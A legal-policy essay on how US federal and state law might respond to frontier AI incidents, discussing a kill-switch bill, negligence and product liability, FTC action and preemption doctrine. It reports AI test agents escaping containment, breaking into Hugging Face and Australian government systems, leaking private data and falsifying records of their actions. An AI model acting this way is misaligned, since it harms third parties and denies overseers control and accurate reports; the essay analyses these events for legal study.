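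Hugging Face also didn't know who was attacking it. When it published its account on July 16, it could not identify the model behind the agents. OpenAI made the connection on July 20. If agents had broken into an electricity company instead, federal officials would have spent those days wondering whether a foreign government was responsible, and they would have had to call in the intelligence agencies before learning that it was an accident.

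A foreign government could also exploit an accident. During the July incident, some agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it. If agents did the same with passwords for a defense supplier's network, foreign spies could use them without having attacked anything themselves.

These are good reasons for federal agencies to hear about an incident early and have authority to act, but they don't show that a state must stay out. New York's financial regulator, for example, questioned companies about the SolarWinds attack while federal officials dealt with Russia.

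### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so he had most of the bill ready before the public knew about the attack.

The bill covers AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million of computing power, priced at American cloud rates. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The state laws use the same $500 million threshold but count all of a company's revenue. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions each year.

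Covered companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and report any of these incidents within 15 days:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

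If DHS found that an incident had occurred, it could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. It could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to DHS would not suspend the order.

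The bill also takes the security approach to secrecy, because it would exempt the companies' nonpublic filings from federal and state public-records laws. The draft does not compensate victims, but no other clause in it displaces state law, so Hugging Face could still sue under state law after DHS had shut a model down.

Lieu evidently doesn't think a federal shutdown power requires states to stop regulating AI. He would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His kill switch bill was still in committee in late November, though he wanted Congress to pass it before January.

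The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not offer to anyone. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a serious defense.

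Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power immediately against an intrusion. He also feared that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. The July timeline supports his first point, because OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face, and DHS could not have stopped an attack OpenAI hadn't noticed. The power would matter more if a company knew what its model was doing and refused to turn it off.

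### The product-safety case

Described without the talk of swarms, the July incident looks like an industrial accident. A company ran a dangerous test, its containment failed, and a bystander had to pay for repairs. The White House framework's objection to penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct doesn't apply here, because no third party misused the model.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has made much the same distinction. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, partly because other people would be using the tool to deceive. But, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson suggested after the Hugging Face attack that developers should answer for their own agents, and he wanted to try existing product-liability and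 consumer-protection law before asking for new laws.

Ferguson also objected to describing agents as if they "break loose". He said audit trails showed systems carrying out their instructions, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. OpenAI, by contrast, described dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both descriptions are partly right about what happened in July. OpenAI told the agents to exploit software in a test, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.

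That difference matters a great deal in criminal law, because the main federal hacking statute requires prosecutors to prove that someone knowingly gained access without permission. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI and cybersecurity, thought the defense of not knowing would weaken with each new incident, because companies now know what their agents can do.

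Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the attack would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". An employer generally has to pay for harm its employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. But the law does not treat software as an employee, so Hugging Face would need another basis for its claim.

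### Negligence

Negligence is the most obvious basis for liability, because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, not on what the agents intended. In a 2024 primer for RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, already exposes developers to significant risk if they are careless in testing or deploying advanced models. They also warned that courts in different states might apply tort law differently.

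Hugging Face would have useful evidence of carelessness. OpenAI's timeline puts the first unauthorized message between agents on May 12 and the first unintended internet access on May 26. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviors in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand the significance of these behaviors, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

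OpenAI could reply that it had isolated the test and that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. A jury would have to decide whether that isolation was enough for a model with most of its usual restraints removed. Any weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security might also reduce the damages it could recover.

The type of loss may be the bigger obstacle. Negligence law usually compensates people for injuries and damaged property, but often not for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove thousands of residents away. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that compromised servers and data count as damaged property, or that its relationship with OpenAI justified an exception.

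### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product-liability law covers defective designs and inadequate warnings. If a hospital bought an agent to arrange appointments, and the agent deleted a neighboring clinic's patient records to free up slots, the clinic could argue that the developer should have limited the agent's access or warned the hospital about this behavior. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide.

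In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings, while leaving states free to give people stronger protection. The bill therefore treats harm from AI as a product-safety matter for which the federal government and the states share responsibility.

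"Product safety" describes the Hugging Face attack poorly, though, because the test was more like an experiment that escaped from a laboratory. Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI had not released the main model and never meant to.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a rule that would fit such an experiment better. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A developer would then pay for the resulting harm even if it had taken reasonable care. A 2025 Rhode Island bill took a related approach by making developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the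 model, if a human who behaved as the model did would have been liable.

Weil recognizes that a large enough disaster would bankrupt a developer before it had paid everyone, so the threat of lawsuits wouldn't deter it enough. He proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The Hugging Face attack comes close to fitting this description, since OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face's repairs cost $5 million, punitive damages would probably stay below $50 million, which may be too little to change how a company of OpenAI's size tests its models.

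Lawsuits can't stop an attack in progress, and a settlement may keep the facts secret. These are reasons to add regulation, including federal regulation, but not to take away the right to sue. Even in nuclear safety, which states can't regulate, the Supreme Court's decision in *Silkwood* let injured people sue under state law.

### Which officials responded

Law enforcement was the first part of government involved, because Hugging Face reported a crime before it knew who was responsible. Congress then treated the problem as both a national-security matter and a product-safety harm. Lieu's bill went to the House Homeland Security Committee, and a Senate homeland-security subcommittee held the hearing at which Ohm discussed liability. California sued in November for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The rule on financial losses should be less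 of an obstacle for the state than it would be for Hugging Face, to the extent that the state wants court-ordered changes rather than compensation.

The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on October 14, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi's source said the inquiry concerned possible consumer-protection violations and that the agency also planned to make top executives testify.

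Consumer protection is an awkward fit for an attack on another technology company. The FTC would have a better case if OpenAI had promised customers that it kept its models contained while knowing that it didn't. The agency's interest in marketing materials suggests it is looking for something like this. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day under their own consumer-protection laws, but that suit is about whether OpenAI misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

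Ferguson is also a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October. Curi reports that, after Anthropic's models misused government systems, the group announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. Ferguson has therefore worked on the problem both as a consumer regulator and as a member of a White House task force. The federal government's most intrusive reported inquiry relies on consumer-protection law, which would make it hard for a developer to argue that loss of control is inherently a security matter.

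### The Australian Medicare portal

The national-security argument is stronger when the victim is a foreign government. In late September, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government systems without permission, in a case involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Australian officials had to deal with an intrusion from an American company, and only the federal government can represent the United States in discussing it with them.

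Australia is an ally and OpenAI came forward, so the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding was small. It would be greater if AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry's systems during a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese officials might think someone in Washington had ordered it. The President would need the facts at once, and perhaps the power to shut the model down while he explained.

Australia could still seek compensation like any other victim. Foreign governments that the United States recognizes can sue in American courts, and in *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978) the Supreme Court let several of them sue drug companies under American antitrust law. A California judge could decide whether OpenAI had been careless in testing its models without passing judgment on Australia's government. The problem in *Zschernig* was that Oregon courts had passed judgment on foreign governments when deciding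 inheritance cases.

California would exceed its authority if its governor negotiated a settlement with the Australian government and promised new limits on American developers. The Constitution forbids states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, although courts have allowed some minor ones without it.

### Sorting incidents by severity and remedy

Another approach is to set the cause aside at first and consider how serious the harm is and what response it requires. The United States already handles plane crashes in roughly this way. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, the FBI began a criminal investigation alongside the safety investigation, and neither had to wait until someone determined whether a bomb, a missile or a mechanical fault was responsible. The FBI found no evidence of an attack, and the safety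 investigators eventually blamed an explosion in a fuel tank. Families sued Boeing and the airline.

Judging AI incidents by severity is practical because their cause may be unclear for days, but the test is less useful than it sounds because severity can mean either actual or potential damage. The Hugging Face attack falls far below most thresholds for actual damage. If potential damage counts, almost any escape by a frontier model might count as a catastrophe, and the federal government could claim authority over nearly all of them.

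SB 53's thresholds can exclude an incident that serves as a warning. The attack did far less harm than the act's definition of catastrophic risk requires, and its loss-of-control provision doesn't apply because nobody was injured. California would have to rely on the provision about models that deceive their developers. Some agents falsified records of their actions, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. OpenAI could therefore argue that the act didn't require it to report the attack, even though it is the best-known loss of control so far.

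The remedy is a better guide than the cause to whether a loss of control is a national-security matter or a product-safety harm. Retaliation, diplomacy and intelligence work belong to the federal government whatever caused the incident. Compensation can remain with the courts, usually under state law, unless Congress decides otherwise. The federal and state governments can both require reports and precautions. An incident involving a model built to Pentagon specifications may need different treatment, because *Boyle* can shield federal contractors from state tort claims over design defects.

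An emergency shutdown is the hardest remedy to assign to either the states or the federal government. California could ask a judge to order a San Francisco developer to turn off a dangerous model, and that might be the fastest option if the federal government did nothing. But people in other states would lose the model too, and a federal official is better placed to weigh their needs. Congress could reasonably reserve nationwide shutdowns to DHS, as long as it gave DHS the power to order them.

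A state does not have to wait for a disaster before asking for information. California could amend SB 53 to require developers to report whenever their models break into someone else's computers without permission, regardless of the damage and even if it happened during a test. The state would not have to decide whether the incident was an accident or a threat to national security, and it could send the report to federal officials who might be able to tell.

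## What federal law covers now and what congressional silence means

It is already a federal crime to make a biological weapon or hack into a hospital, so Congress has not left catastrophic AI risk entirely unregulated. But Congress wrote most of the relevant laws with human criminals or foreign threats in mind, and few of them require AI developers to take precautions.

| Federal measure | What it does | Does it bind a developer before harm occurs? |
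|---|---|---|
| Biological-weapons crimes | Punish people who knowingly make such a weapon or help with one | Only if the developer knows about the weapon |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Punishes knowing or intentional break-ins | Yes, but it creates no duty to test or contain a model |
| Defense Production Act | Lets the President give government orders priority and collect information from industry | Only if the President uses it |
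| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Lets the President block dealings that involve foreigners | Only if the President uses it |
| Export controls | Require licences for some exports | Yes, for exports |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Bans unfair and deceptive business practices | Yes, in general terms |
| Federal model testing | Evaluates models that developers submit | No |
| White House accord | Records companies' promises about controls and audits | No |

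### Crimes that depend on knowledge

The federal biological-weapons statute allows a life sentence for anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon. It also covers attempts, so the FBI can arrest someone who is still growing a pathogen. A separate statute punishes anyone who teaches another person to make a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that the student intends to use it in a violent federal crime.

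These laws can stop a terrorist before he hurts anyone, but they don't require a developer to find out whether its model would help him. If a company released a model without any biological testing and someone used it to learn how to make a pathogen, the company would almost certainly not be guilty, though the person who used the model would be. A prosecutor could argue that the company deliberately avoided learning the truth, which courts can treat as knowledge, but only if the company believed that a crime was highly probable.

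Some AI developers monitor their users for misuse, though federal law doesn't generally require it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had shut down multiple potential efforts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Federal law also doesn't generally require a company to tell the authorities about a crime it discovers.

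Liability under the hacking statute also depends on what a person knew or intended. The statute lets victims sue, but Congress excluded claims for the negligent design of software. That exclusion applies only to suits under the federal statute, so Hugging Face could still bring a negligence claim under state law.

Even a federal statute on weapons of mass destruction doesn't necessarily end state authority over the subject. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, put toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had become pregnant by Bond's husband. Federal prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the international ban on chemical weapons. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that her conviction could not stand. Six reasoned that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the law to cover a local assault, which states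 normally prosecute. The federal law would cover a mass poisoning, but a state could prosecute that too.

### Powers the President could use

In October 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute from 1950, and ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report on their training, safety tests and protection of model weights. No other federal measure has resembled SB 53 as closely. Commerce proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but never completed them, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office.

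Another President could try to require safety reports again without a new AI statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act, most of which expires every few years. Critics doubted that a law about industrial supplies could authorize a permanent system of safety reports, and no court settled the point. The reports Biden required would have gone to the government, while SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks.

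The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is less useful for safety at home. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. He could cut a Chinese company off from a model, but he could hardly use the act to stop a California developer from offering the same model to Californians. A wartime section of the Communications Act lets him close facilities for wire communication after he proclaims a war or a threat of war. That section might let him disconnect a data center whose model was out of control, though nobody has tested that reading.

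These powers give a developer little basis for challenging SB 53, because a state law can't obstruct a federal program that doesn't exist. If a President revived the reports Biden required, the developer could argue that SB 53 conflicts with them, but having to describe the same tests to two governments probably wouldn't count as a conflict.

### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission Act comes nearest to a general duty of care. It bans practices likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. The FTC can therefore act before anyone is harmed. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel chain's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole guests' payment details. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency sue Wyndham over its careless security, even though no federal rule specified what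 security a hotel needed.

The FTC could bring a similar case against a developer that was careless about containing its models. It would have to show a likely injury to consumers, which may be difficult if the victims are other companies. The developer also might not learn what the act required until the agency sued.

States enforce their own versions of this law alongside the FTC. California's November suit against OpenAI rests partly on one of them, the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The closest thing to a federal duty of care for frontier developers is therefore in a field the states already share with the federal government.

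### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluates models under agreements with their developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

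The administration finished its testing framework in August but kept it confidential, so outsiders can't tell what standards companies are asked to meet. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". A tester who finds a dangerous ability may well persuade the developer to fix it, but a developer can also release its model despite a bad result, or not submit it at all.

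On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). They promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common method of testing and appoints no common auditor. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reports that the accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

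A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. If a company told customers that an outside evaluator was checking its models when it had hired nobody, the FTC could treat that as deception. But the company could avoid future charges of deception by withdrawing the promise, whereas it can't withdraw from a duty under SB 53.

### Binding measures since October

The federal government has taken some binding steps since the accord, but none reported by early December 2026 gives frontier developers a general duty to assess or reduce catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to chips applies to suppliers and foreign data centers, and the new screening requirement for synthetic DNA applies to federally funded researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic must answer the FTC's October demands for documents, but those demands are part of an investigation and don't set a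 safety standard.

In an October 13 memorandum, Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force at the Justice Department. It will write guidance on prosecuting AI crimes and judging companies' compliance programs, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors consider such programs when they decide whether to charge a company, so developers have a reason to read the guidance, though ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

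The White House's separate Super Intelligence Force also announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. A presidential task force can't make such a mandate legally binding on private companies unless a statute allows it, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI incidents. The Defense Production Act might support a demand for information, but it would be a much weaker basis for ordering a developer to repair a model.

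### When a decision not to regulate displaces state law

Federal law has no counterpart to SB 53, and a developer might argue that the gap is itself a federal decision. The Supreme Court left room for this argument in *Arkansas Electric Cooperative v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983). Arkansas wanted to regulate the wholesale prices a power cooperative charged its members, and a federal agency had ruled years earlier that it had no jurisdiction over such cooperatives.

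The Court said that a federal decision not to regulate can displace state law as fully as a regulation can, if it amounts to an authoritative judgment that the area is "best left unregulated". It found no such judgment, because the agency had decided only that Congress had not given it authority to regulate. The Court also abandoned the rigid rule from *Attleboro*, the 1927 decision that stopped Rhode Island from regulating electricity sold to Massachusetts. It instead weighed the local benefits of Arkansas's regulation against the burden on interstate trade, and upheld the regulation.

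Labor law offers a clearer example of a deliberate gap. Workers at a Wisconsin company refused overtime during contract negotiations, and a state commission ordered them to stop. In *Machinists v. Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission* (1976), the Court overturned the order even though federal law did not expressly protect the refusal. Congress had regulated strikes and bargaining in detail, and the Court concluded that Congress had meant to leave this tactic to workers and employers.

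In *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), the Court explained why a gap usually has no such effect. Federal controls on oil prices ended in 1981, and five years later Puerto Rico limited the profit margins of gasoline wholesalers. Oil companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market and that Puerto Rico was undoing that choice.

The companies lost, and no justice dissented. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that preemption can follow from "inaction joined with action", such as when a comprehensive statute deliberately leaves part of its subject free of controls. After the price controls expired, no federal statute remained to support that inference. Members of Congress may have believed in free markets, but they had not enacted a law that imposed them on Puerto Rico.

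*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) arose after Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker under state law for not fitting a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards and decided in 1990 not to require them.

The Court unanimously let the suit continue. The Coast Guard had found too little accident data to justify a rule and no guard that suited every boat. It had not concluded that boats were safer without guards or that states should leave the matter alone. By contrast, regulators in *Geier*, the airbag case, had a positive reason to let carmakers choose among different restraints, and the state claim would have removed that choice.

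The developer's best candidate for the missing "action" is probably the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The developer could argue that Congress preferred voluntary standards to compulsory ones, but asking for guidance is even further from banning state rules than the Coast Guard's decision was. The act also contains no comprehensive regulatory system from which Congress could have deliberately exempted frontier developers.

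The argument would be much stronger if Congress gave CAISI power to require safety frameworks and CAISI then decided, after study, that mandatory publication made models more dangerous, for example because the documents helped attackers find weaknesses. A state that still required publication would frustrate a federal judgment, as the state claim did in *Geier*.

### What the 99–1 vote means

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By then senators had turned the House's flat ban into a funding condition. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have had to stop enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years.

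A developer can't use that history against SB 53, because *Isla Petroleum* requires a statute or a constitutional provision for preemption, and the moratorium never became law. The House's earlier vote for it doesn't bind California, just as the oil companies' theory about free markets didn't bind Puerto Rico in that case.

California can't treat the vote as permission either. Only one chamber voted to delete the clause, and the enacted budget law does not approve any state's AI rules. The Supreme Court warned in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV* (1990) that a rejected proposal is weak evidence, because legislators can reject it for different reasons. Alvarez, for example, thinks the moratorium failed because of how it was drafted.

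Congress can authorize state laws that would otherwise burden interstate trade too heavily, so clear permission would help California. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), the Court required Congress to make such permission unmistakably clear. The 99–1 vote falls far short of that standard, so a developer could still challenge SB 53 as too heavy a burden on interstate trade, and California would have to defend the law on the merits.

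### Whether the President can fill the gap

Five months after the Senate vote, on December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast reports. This funding restriction closely resembles the condition the Senate had rejected, though it applies to money from an earlier law.

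An executive order can direct federal officials, but a state law stays in force until a court finds that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that the President can't supply the missing federal law himself. On this view, conditions on federal grants must also come from Congress, relate to the grant's purpose and be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting.

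The steel seizure case supports that argument. In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he feared would damage the war effort in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. Justices in the majority pointed out that Congress had considered giving Presidents such a power in 1947 and had decided against it. Congress's rejection of a proposal may have little bearing on what the states can do, but it weakens a President's claim that Congress has quietly approved the same measure.

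**The task force and Colorado.** Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force in January 2026. On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force. xAI had raised free speech, vagueness and equal protection claims in addition to its trade argument.

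The government claimed only that the act violated equal protection. It argued that requiring developers to prevent unintentional discrimination would push them to treat people differently by race and sex, and that the act's exemption for systems meant to increase diversity allowed deliberate discrimination. In the Justice Department's announcement (2026), one official added that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security", but the department did not base its challenge on that. Colorado replaced the act with a narrower, notice-based law on May 14, before any court had ruled on the suits.

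The Super Intelligence Task Force has since absorbed the original task force, including its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The Justice Department's National Security Division has a seat on it. That could make a national-security challenge to a state law more likely, but Blanche's memorandum mostly concerns people who misuse AI.

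No publicly reported suit appears to have challenged the frontier-safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. No reported challenge to a state law regulating AI developers appears to have relied on a foreign-affairs argument, either. *Alario* addressed foreign affairs, but it concerned Montana's ban on TikTok. xAI's other suit, over California's training-data law, is before the Ninth Circuit after a trial judge refused to block the law.

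OpenAI could also raise the question as a defense, arguing that federal authority over national security bars California's nuisance suit. In November a coalition of consumer and online-safety groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If those groups rely on state law, this defense would be stronger for the companies than for a developer that objects to publishing a document, because a court order freezing development would affect the whole country.

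The Justice Department doesn't need a federal statute to defeat a state law if it can show that the law violates the dormant Commerce Clause. That will be difficult, according to Harvard Law Review. In an early internet case, a federal judge struck down a New York law on online material partly because publishers couldn't tell where their readers were. Companies can now locate users and change a service state by state. That answers the same objection to state rules on what a chatbot shows people, but not Frazier's objection to rules on training. SB 53 regulates neither, so the government would need evidence that its requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents burden trade far more than they benefit Californians.

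**The FTC's proposed statement.** On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement of its theory that federal law can displace measures like Colorado's original act. Executive Order 14365 had called for the agency to explain when a state law that requires a model to alter truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deception. Even if the FTC's theory is right, it would have little effect on SB 53, which requires developers to be truthful about their safety practices and doesn't regulate their models' outputs.

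The FTC's authorship alone would also give the statement little weight in court. Diana Levine lost her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and she sued the manufacturer for an inadequate warning. The Food and Drug Administration had declared that its labeling rules preempted suits like hers. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for her 6–3. It refused to defer to the agency's declaration because Congress had not authorized the agency to preempt state law directly and the agency had reversed its earlier position without giving the states a chance to comment. The FTC has asked for comments, but it would still have to identify a real conflict between state law and a federal statute or valid regulation.

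### Why Congress can't simply order states not to legislate

Congress can displace the state frontier laws if it does so in a form the Constitution allows. Since *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not order state legislatures to pass laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports-betting case, the Court held that Congress also may not forbid them to pass laws.

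New Jersey wanted to allow betting at casinos and racetracks, but a federal law prohibited the state from doing so. Justice Samuel Alito compared that law to a system in which "federal officers were installed in state legislative chambers" to stop votes on particular bills. Part of his concern was that voters may blame New Jersey for a ban that Congress makes it keep, whereas if Congress itself bans betting, voters know whom to blame and the federal government pays to enforce the ban.

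Under *Murphy*, a preemption law must rest on one of Congress's own powers and must regulate private people or companies, either by imposing duties on them or by giving them rights. The law's text doesn't have to mention those rights. The Airline Deregulation Act passed this test even though its text told states not to enact or enforce laws on fares. The Court explained field preemption in the same way. When Congress takes over the registration of foreigners, it gives them a right not to register under state rules as well.

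The validity of a bare moratorium on state AI laws would therefore depend partly on its drafting. A statute giving developers a ten-year right to train and release models free of state rules on catastrophic risk would very probably be valid, even if Congress imposed no safety duties in return. A statute that read only "no state may enact a law on artificial intelligence" would be easier to challenge, because it would not identify the companies or the right it was supposed to protect. Its defenders would compare it to the airline act, and a court might accept the comparison for state laws that regulate developers.

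A funding condition mostly avoids this problem, because a state can refuse the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of some highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Senate's version of the moratorium took this approach, which is one reason its defeat is weak evidence about whether a direct ban would have been constitutional.

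The broadest kind of moratorium would also cover rules that states make for themselves. Virginia's order keeping DeepSeek off government devices restricts what software state employees can use and doesn't regulate private developers. Congress could apply a general rule about AI to both public and private employers, but a law that only barred Virginia from managing its own computers would look much more like the order to New Jersey in *Murphy* than like airline deregulation.
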